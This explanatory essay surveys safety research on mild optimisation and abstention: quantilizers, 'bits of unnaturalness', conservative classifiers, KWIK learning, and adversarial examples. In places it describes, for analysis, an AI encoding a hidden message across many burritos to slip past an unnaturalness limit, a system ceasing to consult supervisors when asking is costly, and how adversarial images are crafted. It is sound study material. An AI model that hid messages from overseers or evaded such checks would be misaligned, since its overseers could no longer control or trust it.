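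### When the worst case is everything

A commenter on Taylor's post thought quantilizers were a neat idea but questioned how useful the bound was. The main reason to use a quantilizer is that an edge case might destroy humanity's whole future, while most of the actions a quantilizer picks would not. The commenter objected that "there are no guarantees" of this.

Suppose, for example, that an ordinary plan has one chance in 10^12 of killing all eight billion people, which is 0.008 expected deaths. A quantilizer that samples from the top 1% of plans could raise this to 0.8 expected deaths per plan without breaking the bound, which is far too many for the task of getting lunch. People also couldn't learn from experience whether the original chance was one in 10^12 or one in 10^15.

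The objection is much weaker for some jobs than for others. If there is essentially no chance that a kitchen makes a burrito that ends the world, multiplying that chance by 100 still leaves essentially none. The bound is useful when the designers have good reason to trust even the rarest products of the natural process. A distribution of plans people might make for running a large company would be harder to trust in this way than a distribution of lunches.

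### New machines, butterflies and cold burritos

Taylor herself raised several problems with the measure. One is that it can paralyse the system, because any new method makes burritos that older methods were unlikely to make. For example, a press might make almost perfectly round tortillas, which cooks working by hand manage once in a trillion attempts. Its burritos would be safe, but they would have about 40 bits of unnaturalness, so a system with a limit of 10 bits couldn't use the press. Taylor saw no clear solution, since one would require knowing which departures from the natural distribution are safe.

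Taylor and colleagues later described a related difficulty. A system may detect much finer differences than it can reproduce. For example, it might be unable to get the exact shades of paint on the objects it has to imitate. It would then classify everything it could make as unnatural.

Adding more examples can even make this slightly worse. Suppose all the examples are beef burritos and the trainers add an equal number of bean burritos. About half the probability in *b* moves to bean burritos, so a factory that prints only beef gains one bit of unnaturalness, although the trainers meant to allow more variety. Taylor wasn't sure this was a problem, because it takes many new examples to have much effect, and designers could raise the limit as they add them.

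Butterfly effects are harder to deal with. Making one burrito might change the course of history, for better or worse. Normally these possibilities roughly cancel out. But if the AI could tell which burritos would have bad consequences, it could print only those. They make up about half of all burritos, so this choice would count as a deviation of only one bit. The guarantee still holds, since expected harm no more than doubles, but it doesn't account for the benefits that used to balance the harm. A commenter suggested having the AI predict the future with and without each burrito. If the two predictions differed greatly for only a few burritos, those would be the worrying ones. If they differed greatly for many burritos, the AI could probably foresee butterfly effects, and the designers would know they had this problem.

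Another commenter proposed making burritos that contain little information beyond what is in some good recipes. In practice, this means preferring individual burritos with a high probability. The reply was that nearly all the information in a burrito concerns the random positions of its atoms. A large, warm burrito has far more possible arrangements of atoms than a small, cold one, so each arrangement is less likely, and the proposal would therefore favor tiny frozen crystals.

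Limiting the complexity of the change from *b* to *f* seemed more promising. One could write *b* as a computer program and allow only short edits to it. A short edit might be enough to turn mediocre burritos into fancy ones but not to describe a hostile nanomachine. Someone would still have to work out how long an edit is needed to describe a nanomachine.

### A message in 330,000 burritos

Taylor sees a bigger problem when the system makes many burritos. If one burrito has 10 bits of unnaturalness, two independent ones have 20 and a hundred have 1,000. The total doesn't matter if each burrito causes harm separately, because the expected number of poisonings is still at most 1,024 times the natural number. But it does matter when the harm depends on the burritos in combination, as in Taylor's example of a dangerous message.

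Suppose a burrito has 1,000 small features, such as which way up a particular bean lies, and each is naturally a coin toss. A system uses these features to send a message of 1,000 binary digits, one per feature. It raises the probability that each feature matches its digit from 50% to about 50.35%. Each change adds 0.01 bits of unnaturalness, so a whole burrito has 10 bits. One burrito reveals almost nothing about the message, but someone who recorded the features of about 330,000 burritos could average out the noise and almost certainly read all 1,000 digits.

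The same mathematics appears in later research on copyright. In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) wanted to stop models that generate text or images from reproducing works they were trained on. They compare a model with a "safe" one that never had access to a given work. If no output is more than 2^*k* times as likely under the model as under the safe one, then the model's chance of producing something similar to the work is also at most 2^*k* times as high. A safe model has almost no chance of reproducing a long text by accident, so the other model's chance is still very small when *k* is only a few bits.

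One way to build such a model is to split the training data so that each work is in only one half, and train a model on each half. The combined model gives each output the smaller of the two models' probabilities, then scales these probabilities up so that they sum to 1. If the two models overlap by half, the scaling doubles the probabilities, so the combined model stays within one bit of both models, including the one that never saw a given work.

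*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) makes Taylor's worry rigorous by proving that this kind of limit doesn't protect against repeated requests. For any *k* above zero, there are models that stay within *k* bits of pure coin tosses on every prompt, but from which a user can recover the entire training set, word for word, with probability above 99%. The number of prompts needed grows only moderately with the size of the training set and with 1/*k*.

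Limiting longer stretches of output solves part of this problem. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) sets a budget for how far a whole text may depart from a safe model, so departures can't build up from word to word. But each prompt gets its own budget, and a user can send more than one. The method also mainly limits an average, the KL divergence, whereas Taylor limits the largest probability ratio. Suppose a nanomachine burrito has a natural probability of 2^−100 and a system makes it once in a thousand times. That counts as 90 bits under Taylor's measure but adds only about 0.09 bits to the average. For this reason, a commenter on her post suspected that the maximum would be harder to exploit.

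Quantilizers have the same problem when used repeatedly. Picking from the top 1% on ten successive days makes some sequences of choices 100^10 times as likely as they would be without that selection. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to sequences of decisions, but it generalises an approach that assumes the harms from separate decisions are independent. The parts of a message are harmful only in combination, so the assumption fails for them.

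Taylor's own suggestion was to measure the process that chooses *f*, starting from a natural distribution over cooks with different habits. If the system makes no cook more than 2^*u* times as likely as this distribution does, then no sequence of burritos becomes more than 2^*u* times as likely either, so the total no longer grows with the number of burritos. A cook who hides messages in the beans would be extremely rare in the natural distribution, so even a large *u* might be acceptable. But the designers would need good information about how cooks vary, which they couldn't get from five burritos.

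### The radioactive burrito

The measure also depends on *b* being right. In Armstrong's story of the gamma-ray burst, *b* comes to require extra carbon-14, so later burritos without it have zero probability, and making one counts as infinitely unnatural.

The designers might respond by giving the system more options. In *the radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples*, the example burritos came in tin foil and bits of foil sometimes got into the food, so the system has learned that burritos can contain some metal. The new options include burritos full of nanomachines that filter out ordinary carbon-12 atoms, which restores the expected share of carbon-14. These burritos have some probability under *b*, so adding them makes the feasible set *less* unnatural.

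Taylor asked whether such burritos would be very unnatural, since natural ones don't contain nanomachines. Armstrong agreed that they would be, but said that *b* rules out every normal burrito without ruling these out. He added that he should perhaps have chosen a better example. His general point was that a biased sample can make strong optimisation look natural, because strong optimisation can reproduce a bias that ordinary cooking can't.

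Solomonoff induction wouldn't completely rule out normal burritos, because it gives nothing a probability of zero. Whether they are more probable than burritos with nanomachines depends on what *b* assumes about radiation. A burrito contains a few trillion atoms of carbon-14. If the burst doubled that number and *b* treats the doubled level as a fixed law, a normal burrito is about a million standard deviations off, and a burrito with nanomachines could easily be more probable. If *b* allows the level to change from one harvest to the next, five examples can't make it very probable that the level never changes. The normal level then adds only a few bits to a burrito's improbability, far fewer than a working nanomachine would.

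The guarantee holds even in the bad case. If the nanomachines bring the unnaturalness down from 60 bits to 50, a system with a limit of 10 bits would print neither burrito. Armstrong's example is a problem for designers who treat falling unnaturalness as a sign of progress, or who keep adding options until the system prints something. All but about one in a thousand of the burritos it then printed would contain nanomachines.

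### Where a trusted distribution comes from

Quantilizers depend just as heavily on their starting distribution. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) examines decision rules for power-seeking, including quantilizers that start from a uniform distribution. A uniform distribution gives every option the same probability, so it contains no information about what is normal, and picking at random from the top-ranked options offers little protection.

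Nobody knows how to write down a distribution of safe actions, so *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers training a model on what people do and asking it how a good person would carry out the task. A single sample should be about as safe and as capable as a person. Choosing the best of a thousand samples adds only about 10 bits of selection and requires a thousand times as much computation. More samples also raise the chance that one comes from something like a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist. The post concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful. A commenter replied that quantilizers should be compared with other kinds of powerful AI, and can be safer than those if their training distribution is safe. That seems right, but it is hard to ensure that the distribution is safe.

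Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, do not need to trust any particular distribution. They assume that some of several models are safe, without knowing which. For example, there might be three models, of which the designers assume two are safe. The algorithm draws an answer from a randomly chosen model and computes the probability that each of the three would give that answer. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the two lowest probabilities divided by the average of all three. An answer that only one model would ever give is therefore almost certain to be rejected. After *R* rejections, the algorithm declines to answer.

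The risk of a harmful answer is at most *R* times the average risk of the two safest models. If that average is one in a million and *R* is 100, the risk is at most one in 10,000. The guarantee covers one prompt at a time, so information can still leak over many prompts.

Paralysis is again a problem too, because even harmless language models may rarely give the same answer a similar probability. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the algorithm declines about 37% of the time with *R* at 100. If the chance is one in a million, it almost always declines. To answer more than half the time, it would need an *R* of about 700,000, and multiplying a one-in-a-million risk by 700,000 gives 70%.

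## The moral-judgment classifier: declining to answer unfamiliar questions

A burrito maker's search may take it outside the range of its examples. A system that only answers questions can also end up outside that range, because other people choose the questions. Taylor's example is an automated system for moral judgments. Its designers train a classifier on people's answers to ordinary moral problems. The classifier then has to judge whether tiling the universe with tiny smiley faces would be a good idea.

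The designers can't infer much from the classifier's record on ordinary problems about how it will do on an unfamiliar one. Statistical theory guarantees that a classifier that does well on enough training examples will do about as well on new ones, but only if the new ones come from the same distribution. Taylor therefore proposed a conservative classifier that can abstain by passing an unfamiliar question to a person. The rule for when to abstain uses the same probability ratio as the bits of unnaturalness.

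### The worst case that fits the training data

Let *c*(*x*) be the cost of relying on the classifier's answer to question *x*. Nobody knows *c*, but training has shown that it averages at most 1 over the training questions. Asking a person always costs *k*. The system knows the distribution of training questions, *p*_train, and has its own forecast of the next question, *p*_test. It has to choose π(*x*), the probability of relying on the classifier if the next question is *x*. The expected cost is then

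E_test[π(*x*)*c*(*x*) + (1 − π(*x*))*k*]

The aim is to keep this total low even for the worst *c* that fits the training results. Suppose one question *x* causes all the harm. If it makes up a share *p*_train(*x*) of the training questions, its harm can be as large as 1/*p*_train(*x*) without raising the training average above 1. It then adds π(*x*)*p*_test(*x*)/*p*_train(*x*) to the total. Let *d* be the largest value of this expression for any question. Spreading the harm over several questions can't add more than *d*, because the result is an average of their values. In the worst case, the total is *d* plus *k* times the probability of asking.

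For a given *d*, the system should answer as often as the limit allows, which gives Taylor's rule:

π(*x*) = min(1, *d* × *p*_train(*x*)/*p*_test(*x*))

The worst-case cost becomes

*k* × E_test[max(0, 1 − *d* × *p*_train(*x*)/*p*_test(*x*))] + *d*

and the system picks the *d* that makes this smallest. A larger *d* means fewer requests for help but more exposure to bad answers.

### Ordinary and odd questions

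Suppose ordinary questions make up 99% of the training set and odd ones 1%, but the system assigns each new question a 50% chance of being odd. Asking a person carries a penalty of 10. The ratio *p*_train/*p*_test is 1.98 for ordinary questions and 0.02 for odd ones.

As *d* rises from zero, the system answers more questions of both kinds. Each increase of 0.1 reduces expected requests by 1 and adds only 0.1 in possible harm, until *d* reaches 1/1.98, or about 0.505, when the system answers every ordinary question. After that, only odd questions remain, and another increase of 0.1 reduces expected requests by just 0.01. The best *d* is therefore about 0.505, and the system answers odd questions about 1% of the time.

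| Policy | Worst-case expected cost |
|---|---|
| Always rely on the classifier | 50 |
| Always ask a person | 10 |
| Answer ordinary questions, always ask about odd ones | 5.51 |
| Taylor's rule | 5.45 |

Always relying on the classifier leads to such a high average loss because odd questions are rare in training, so each one could have a loss of 100 and the average would still be 1. When odd questions make up half of the new questions, the average rises to 50.

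Taylor found it "somewhat worrying" that the system has some probability of relying on the classifier for any question, however strange. Designers seem able to give this up with little loss, because answering one odd question in a hundred lowers the worst-case cost by only 0.05.

A high value of *k* is more dangerous. Once the penalty for asking exceeds 100, the formula favors answering every question, including the odd ones. A system whose supervisors are slow or hard to reach might therefore stop consulting them about the questions it knows least about.

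The starting assumption, that the average cost in training is at most 1, is also hard to establish if some answers could be catastrophic. Suppose the classifier gets one training question in a billion wrong, at a cost of 10^12. The true average would be at least 1,000, but a sample of a million questions would almost certainly not include such a question.

### Dates, forecasts and consequences

Taylor listed several other flaws. One is that if questions carry a timestamp, every new question is later than all the training questions, so it looks unlike them and the system will almost always abstain. Taylor thought extra constraints on the classifier might prevent this. One could also hide the date from the classifier and leave it out of both distributions, but someone has to decide that dates don't matter. New slang and new names cause the same problem less obviously, and some new features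 do change the right answer.

The rule also needs an accurate forecast. If the system in the example forecast that new questions would look just like the training set, it would set *d* to 1 and answer everything. If half of the questions then turned out to be odd, its worst-case cost would be 50, the same as with no rule. Taylor suggested using many forecasters, at least one of them accurate, and choosing the policy that does best in the worst case. If the system does forecast a kind of question it can't answer, it could also ask people about some examples in advance.

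Taylor extended the rule to a series of questions by replacing *p*_test(*x*) with the number of times the system expects *x* to come up. This assumes that the harm from separate answers adds up, which fails when answers are harmful only in combination, like the parts of a message hidden across many burritos.

It also assumes that the system's choices don't affect later questions, but they often will. If the system approves a hospital's new policy, it may soon face questions that arise only because of that policy. Taylor and colleagues give the example of an army that disguises its tanks after learning that an enemy has a classifier to recognise them, and note that spammers already rewrite their messages to get past filters.

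A later paper by Kalai and Kanade (2021), *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, does without the forecast when questions arrive in a batch. ("OOD" stands for "out of distribution".) Kalai and Kanade start from a family of possible rules and keep every rule that fits the training answers. For any choice of questions to skip, they can calculate how badly the classifier would do on the rest if the least favorable of the remaining rules were the true one. They skip the set of questions that minimizes the sum of this worst-case error and the penalty for skipping. The calculation doesn't involve either distribution.

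Their guarantee nevertheless has nearly the same form as Taylor's formula. In Taylor's notation, the expected cost is at most

*k* × Σ max(0, *p*_test(*x*) − *d* × *p*_train(*x*)) + *d* × (bound on the error for training-like questions)

for whichever *d* of at least 1 makes this smallest. So the learner loses very little by not knowing the distributions. In exchange, it has to know a reasonably simple family of rules that includes the true one, which is a lot to assume about morality.

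### Sunny tanks and cloudy tanks

Taylor's rule depends on how common a question is and doesn't account for what the examples could mean. A learner might instead detect that its examples fit several concepts and prompt the user to choose the intended one.

The usual illustration is a story about the US Army, which supposedly trained a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The network did so well that the researchers became suspicious, and they found that it had only learned to recognise brightness, because all the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on sunny days and all those of American tanks on cloudy days. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* concludes that this probably never happened. Taylor and colleagues do report a similar case, which the machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich described from his own laboratory. A classifier there learned to identify types of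 bugs on microscope slides with remarkable accuracy, but it was using the size of the bubbles in the slides, which differed because people had prepared the slides on different days.

Asking the user about borderline cases isn't enough. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* describes a hypothetical tank classifier that has learned to classify pictures by brightness and tries to find the exact boundary. It shows the user meaningless fields of pixels at medium brightness. The user says that none of them are tanks, and the classifier learns that a tank picture has to be very bright. A useful question would be about a Soviet tank on a cloudy day, but the classifier can't generate that question until it includes the possibility that the labels might depend on tanks.

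Arbital suggests ways to raise that suspicion. The learner could generate random examples of its learned concept and check whether it can tell them apart from the real ones. If the generated examples were bright fields of pixels, they would look nothing like photographs of tanks, which would show that the real examples share something the concept leaves out. Or the designers could block the learned concept and see whether the learner can find a substantially different one that also fits.

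A commenter thought that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could already work out what was going on and predict what a person would say about each of the two concepts. The commenter saw the difficulty as getting the system to care about asking. Another participant objected that if the system also learns what its user wants from examples, nobody can assume that it has already learned this correctly. The commenter agreed, and said that easier inferences could guide harder ones if designers thought carefully about how much to trust the earliest ones. The objection seems right for a learner that starts with very little. It is weaker for one that already knows a lot about people when it first sees the tanks, though such a learner may still not act on what it knows.

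### Never guessing

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) introduced a framework, usually called KWIK, for learners that can decline to answer. A KWIK learner keeps a list of possible concepts and answers only if they all give the same answer. Otherwise it says "I don't know", a person supplies the answer, and the learner removes the concepts that don't fit it. For example, if "Soviet tank" and "bright picture" are both on the list, the learner says "I don't know" when shown a bright picture of an American tank, and removes "bright picture" when told the answer is no. A good KWIK algorithm says "I don't know" only a limited number of times and, under the right conditions, never makes a serious mistake.

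Taylor and colleagues describe KWIK as relaxing the assumption that questions are independent and come from a fixed distribution, though Turner wrote that KWIK makes this assumption. Li and colleagues designed it for learners whose exploration affects which examples they see next. KWIK is therefore attractive for the problem Taylor's rule leaves open.

A learner that must be certain before it answers may have to ask a very large number of questions. Suppose each case consists of 20 yes-or-no features, and exactly one of the 2^20 possible cases deserves a "yes". *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification*, a 2015 analysis, explains that such a learner may need to see 2^20 − 1 cases, more than a million, before it is sure. A learner that always says "no" until someone corrects it makes only one mistake. Whether that is better depends on how harmful the mistake is. A million questions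 may be worth asking if the exceptional case is the one plan that would kill everyone.

*Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning* describes the same difficulty for active learning, in which the learner chooses what to ask. If every question rules out half of the remaining concepts, 20 questions are enough to find the right one among a million. But if the list contains one basic concept and a million variants, each with a single exception in a different place, no question rules out more than one variant. Any list as broad as the one in Solomonoff induction will include such variants. The learner could favor the basic concept because it is simpler, but that would again be a guess.

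Kalai and Kanade point out that abstaining whenever the training data leave the answer open can mean abstaining on everything, even when nothing about the questions has changed. Their method avoids this by counting mistakes over the whole batch. At most one question in a batch of 1,000 can be the exception, so answering them all risks only one mistake. Abstaining on them all is worthwhile only if the penalty for each abstention is less than a thousandth of the penalty for a mistake.

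Taylor and colleagues knew of efficient KWIK algorithms only for simple families of concepts, such as short lists or linear rules with few variables. KWIK's guarantees also require the family to contain the right concept. If it doesn't, the learner may rule out every good approximation and then answer confidently from the concepts that remain. In a version that relaxes this requirement, the number of labels needed can grow exponentially with the number of variables, even for linear rules.

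Conformal prediction is less demanding. It gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one about 95% of the time, provided the order of the questions carries no information. An ambiguous picture gets a set with more than one answer. But Taylor and colleagues consider a 5% error rate inadequate when a single error could be very harmful.

### Charging for volume

Turner's method penalizes a classifier according to the share of inputs it assigns to a known class. It doesn't need a forecast or a list of concepts. The classifier may get a few training examples wrong to avoid extending a class too far, but the pressure to include such examples grows as similar ones accumulate.

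Turner's simplest case in *Open-Category Classification* is an image with a single grey pixel, which can have 256 levels of brightness. Suppose a decision tree answers "cat" if the level is above 191 and "unknown" otherwise. Then the tree assigns 64 of the 256 inputs, or a quarter, to a known class. With more pixels, one multiplies the sizes of the ranges along each path through the tree and adds the results. The work depends on the size of the tree, so there is no need to run the tree on every possible image.

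A neural network has too many possible inputs to try them all. Even a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels can take 256^784 forms, a number with 1,889 digits. Sampling images at random shows little more than whether a class extends indefinitely in some direction, because nearly all random images look like static.

Turner's favorite solution was to compress each image into a short list of numbers and measure volume in the space of those lists. In a high-dimensional space, almost all of a ball's volume is near its surface. With 100 dimensions, over 99% lies in the outermost 5% of the radius. One could therefore scan inwards from the edge of the space, as with lidar, and record where each beam first meets a known class, without exploring the interior. But the number of beams grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A grid with 10 points along each side takes 100 beams to cover one face of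 a three-dimensional space and 10^19 to cover one face of a 20-dimensional space.

The compressed space also has to be able to represent unfamiliar inputs. In *Ambiguity Detection*, an earlier draft, Turner worried that compression might bring back the assumption that new data resemble the old. He later decided that the compressed space would still give a usable approximation of the volumes. That doesn't fully remove the worry, because compression might make a strange input look the same as a familiar one, just as a poisoned burrito can look the same as a safe one on camera.

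Measuring the share of possible inputs that a classifier answers is a problem for moral questions, because nearly all possible strings of text are gibberish. A classifier can call almost the whole space "unknown" and still answer every strange question written in good English. Turner noticed that the raw share would be negligible in the total loss and would have to be rescaled. A logarithmic scale might keep pushing the classifier to decline more questions after it had excluded the gibberish, but it would still give a harmless strange question the same weight as a disastrous one.

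### The price of not knowing what is ordinary

A learner can't guarantee that it will answer all questions correctly if new questions can be completely arbitrary. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes a choice between assuming some structure and sometimes declining to act. In recent theoretical work, how much abstaining helps depends heavily on whether the learner knows what ordinary questions look like.

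In one version of the problem, the learner gets a labelled training set and a batch of new questions. It must reject few questions like those in the training set and make few mistakes on the new questions it accepts. A seemingly cruder learner can only accept or reject the whole batch. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proved that any efficient method for rejecting batches yields an efficient method for rejecting single questions, if neither method relies on a particular training distribution. When the cruder learner rejects a batch, it has in effect detected a difference between the training questions and the new ones. This gives a weak test for single questions, and repeating the process on smaller and smaller regions makes the test strong.

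The equivalence also implies that both tasks are at least as hard as a learning problem that researchers have failed for decades to solve efficiently, even for rules that compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold. Klivans and colleagues avoided this difficulty for such rules by letting the learner choose questions and get them labelled before it sees the new batch. Their result supports Taylor's suggestion of asking people in advance.

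In another version, questions arrive one at a time, and an adversary can insert as many as it likes among the ordinary ones. The learner never finds out which questions were ordinary. Mistakes always count against the learner, and so does abstaining on an ordinary question, but abstaining on an inserted question does not. Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, explain that otherwise an adversary could make good results impossible by inserting enough questions.

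A learner that knows the ordinary distribution can make few mistakes and few needless abstentions. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm for this case. The bounds depend on the VC dimension of the family of rules, which is the largest number of questions that the family can answer in every possible combination. For a VC dimension of 10 and a million questions, the paper's formula gives at most about 480 mistakes and an average of no more than two needless abstentions. For a trillion questions, the limit on mistakes only doubles.

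Without that knowledge, errors grow much faster. In *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, Edelman and Goel (2026) proved that for *T* questions, the total number of mistakes and needless abstentions must grow at least in proportion to √*T*, even for some families with VC dimension 1. In their proof, the adversary divides the questions into about √*T* blocks, each with its own distribution. Only one block, chosen at random, is ordinary, and the learner can't tell which one from the questions. Every abstention therefore has about a 1 in √*T* chance of being needless, and every answer a comparable chance of being wrong. Going from a million questions to a trillion multiplies the minimum total by 1,000. A learner at this minimum can make fewer mistakes only by abstaining more. Blanchard and colleagues found algorithms that achieve this growth rate when the adversary has to choose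 its questions in advance.

Taylor's assumption that the system knows *p*_train is therefore valuable. A system that learns from a stream of users' questions, some of them hostile, doesn't know *p*_train.

Most of these results also assume that the true answers follow some rule in the family, which real moral judgments are unlikely to do. *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) gives the first general guarantees for arbitrary answers, including guarantees for some neural networks. Over *T* questions, the learner can keep needless abstentions, and mistakes beyond those of the best rule in the family, to roughly *T*^(2/3) each. For a million questions, that is on the order of 10,000 of each.

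In practice, classifiers can get worse at abstaining when inputs are unfamiliar, which is when people most need them to abstain. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, a 2025 study, found that classifiers with an option to abstain became overconfident in wrong answers as their inputs moved further from the training data.

### When one mistake is too many

A learner that makes only 480 mistakes in a million answers could still cause a catastrophe if one of those mistakes is deciding to tile the universe. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) therefore multiply the chances of avoiding disaster at each step instead of adding up errors. They prove that, in general, an agent that doesn't keep asking its human mentor for help at a constant rate is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor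 could always avoid one.

The agent can avoid this choice if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn and if what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. It then asks the mentor for help only when a situation is unlike those it has already asked about. Over time, the share of steps on which it needs help approaches zero, and its total risk of catastrophe approaches the mentor's.

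Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended this to agents whose actions permanently change what they face next, the case Taylor's analysis left out. They illustrated the danger with two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that learns only by trying can't tell which is which, but a mentor may know. They proved that an agent with a mentor can learn, without ever starting over, to perform nearly as well as the mentor while asking for help less and less often.

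However, learning can be extremely slow. If it takes *n* numbers to describe a situation, the bound on the agent's total shortfall grows like *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)). With 10 numbers, halving the average shortfall in this bound takes about four million times as many steps. The agent also needs a good measure of similarity. Requests to approve 10 milligrams and 10 grams of a drug look almost identical as text, and an agent that treats them as similar won't ask about the second.

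## The screwdriver: what neural networks learn from examples

A system can decline unfamiliar cases only if it recognises them as unfamiliar. This is harder when the system makes things, because its search can produce objects nobody has seen before. The 2016 research agenda by Taylor and colleagues gives the example of an AI that learns to make screwdrivers from 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects. They want it to make "a pretty average screwdriver". It might instead make an extremely tiny one, which would be cheaper and easier to produce and might still fit the rule it learned.

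Each example is a detailed three-dimensional scan, so the system can't succeed just by fooling a camera. As with the burritos, a concept that only listed the examples would be useless.

### Why the obvious methods fall short

The simplest method is to train a classifier on the 20,000 scans and then search for the object it rates most confidently as a screwdriver. Taylor and colleagues objected that a classifier needs negative examples like the ones it will later have to classify. The training set might contain hammers, spoons and shoes, but the search covers objects that nobody has ever made. Trainers could label some of these objects and add them to the set, but people may find it hard to say whether a very odd object is a screwdriver, and networks trained on such cases still misclassified others.

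Inverse reinforcement learning infers what people want from what they do. A system might watch people choose screwdrivers and work out a way of scoring objects that explains their choices. By default it would still learn a simple way to separate good objects from bad ones, and the object with the highest score could again be an edge case.

In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, one network, the maker, produces objects, and another, the critic, is trained to tell them from the real examples. The maker therefore has no fixed score to maximise. Taylor and colleagues doubted this would work for complex objects, because the critic would always detect details, such as the exact paint, that the maker couldn't match.

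Dimensionality reduction would let the system ignore the paint. It compresses each scan into a short list of important features, perhaps the length of the shaft and the shape of the tip, and a generator then makes new objects that need to match the examples only on those features. The compressor could be an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its inputs and reconstruct them. But, as with Turner's compressed images, a weird object might compress to the same features as an ordinary screwdriver. Anomaly detection, which flags anything unlike the examples, might catch some of these objects. The agenda also suggests admitting only objects that are unambiguously screwdrivers, but then the system has to be good at noticing ambiguity.

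Most of these methods therefore need a network that gives sensible answers about objects unlike its training data.

### Judging one object or choosing among millions

Adversarial examples were already evidence in 2016 that networks often don't. To make one, an attacker calculates how each pixel of a picture affects the network's score for a wrong answer, then changes every pixel slightly to raise that score. A picture 224 pixels on a side has about 150,000 colour values, so many tiny changes can add up to a large change in the score while the picture looks the same to a person.

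A system that searches for the most screwdriver-like object does much the same calculation as an attacker. Its search favors objects that the classifier overrates, even when no one is trying to fool it.

Measuring a classifier's accuracy on typical objects doesn't rule this out. In *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, Ma and Zhao (2026) proved that a scorer can be almost perfectly accurate overall and still give its highest score to the worst candidate. The worst errors, like the rare lethal burritos, can be too uncommon to show up in tests and still be what a search for the highest score finds.

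The damage is much smaller if the errors are random and moderate. Ma and Zhao showed that if errors have a typical size of σ, the best-scoring of *N* candidates is overrated by at most 2σ√(ln *N*) on average. This limit is about 5.3σ for a thousand candidates and 7.4σ for a million, an increase of only 41%. Adversarial examples are worse because the errors can be huge, and the search can use the network's calculations to find them.

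Ma and Zhao recommend testing only the candidates that the scorer chooses. The tester repeatedly draws a batch, lets the scorer choose one candidate, and checks it. About 300 good choices in a row are enough to be 95% sure that fewer than one choice in a hundred is bad. If each batch contains 1,000 candidates, checking random candidates instead could take roughly a thousand times as many tests to give the same assurance. The result no longer holds if anyone retrains the scorer. The method is also a poor way to rule out rare disasters, since showing that fewer than one choice in a million is bad would take about three million checks.

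### Training against the attacks

In adversarial training, engineers alter pictures to fool a network while it learns, and teach it the right answers for them. This helps, but far from completely. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 classifiers trained this way with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the most robust classifier gets 93.6% of unaltered pictures right, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier. The robust classifier's accuracy falls to 75.28% when an attacker can change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the 30 robust classifiers average 73% on unaltered pictures and 47% under an attack half as strong.

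Large models that describe pictures in words have the same weakness. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) attacked a vision-language model using full access to its inner workings. They scored its captions by how closely they matched captions written by people, and the attack lowered the score from 121.3 to 1.6. They also tried replacing the part that processes images with one of the same size that had gone through adversarial training on web-scale data. The attack then lowered the score only from 120.3 to 53.1. The replacement barely changed the score on unaltered pictures and prevented much of the damage. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives examples of altered pictures that current commercial models still misdescribe.

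These tests cover only pictures very close to real ones, but a system that makes things can search much further away. In earlier experiments on small pictures, searches that set robust classifiers against one another often ended in images that people couldn't recognise as anything. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, therefore searched the outputs of an image generator. They took two robust classifiers at a time and looked for a picture that one would confidently call, say, a golden retriever and the other a container ship. They tried up to about 11,000 pictures per run, then showed 1,008 of the results to 60 people, who chose between the two labels.

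People largely agreed with one another. The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85.0–86.8% of the time, while each of the four classifiers matched people's choices only 48.6–51.3% of the time. For every picture, two classifiers disagree and each person has to side with one of them, so the average for the four must be about 50%. Their similar scores are still informative, because they mean that each classifier was wrong, by human standards, about roughly half of its pictures.

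A fairer comparison uses 17 robust classifiers that Reznik and colleagues had not used in the search. These classifiers agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Some errors therefore carry over from one network to another, so checking with a second network gives only partial protection. However, the search could use the generator to make blends of the two classes, an advantage that a maker of ordinary objects might not give it.

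### Noticing the unfamiliar

The agenda's other hope was to detect strange objects and reject them. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, which identified the noise as digits with an average confidence of 91%. But given a random digit and a random noise image, it gave the digit the higher confidence about 90% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This probability, called the AUROC, is still a standard measure of how well a detector separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

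Noise is easy to detect because it looks nothing like a digit. Unfamiliar things that closely resemble familiar ones are harder. In *open-set recognition*, a classifier learns some classes and has to reject everything else. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, trained classifiers on 50 types of aircraft and tested them on those and 50 others. Replacing an older image-processing network with a stronger one raised the share of known aircraft that the system accepted and named correctly from 10.1% to 49.5%. But among unknown aircraft that the classifier identified as a known type with at least 90% confidence, the share that the system accepted also rose, from 48.4% to 86.9%.

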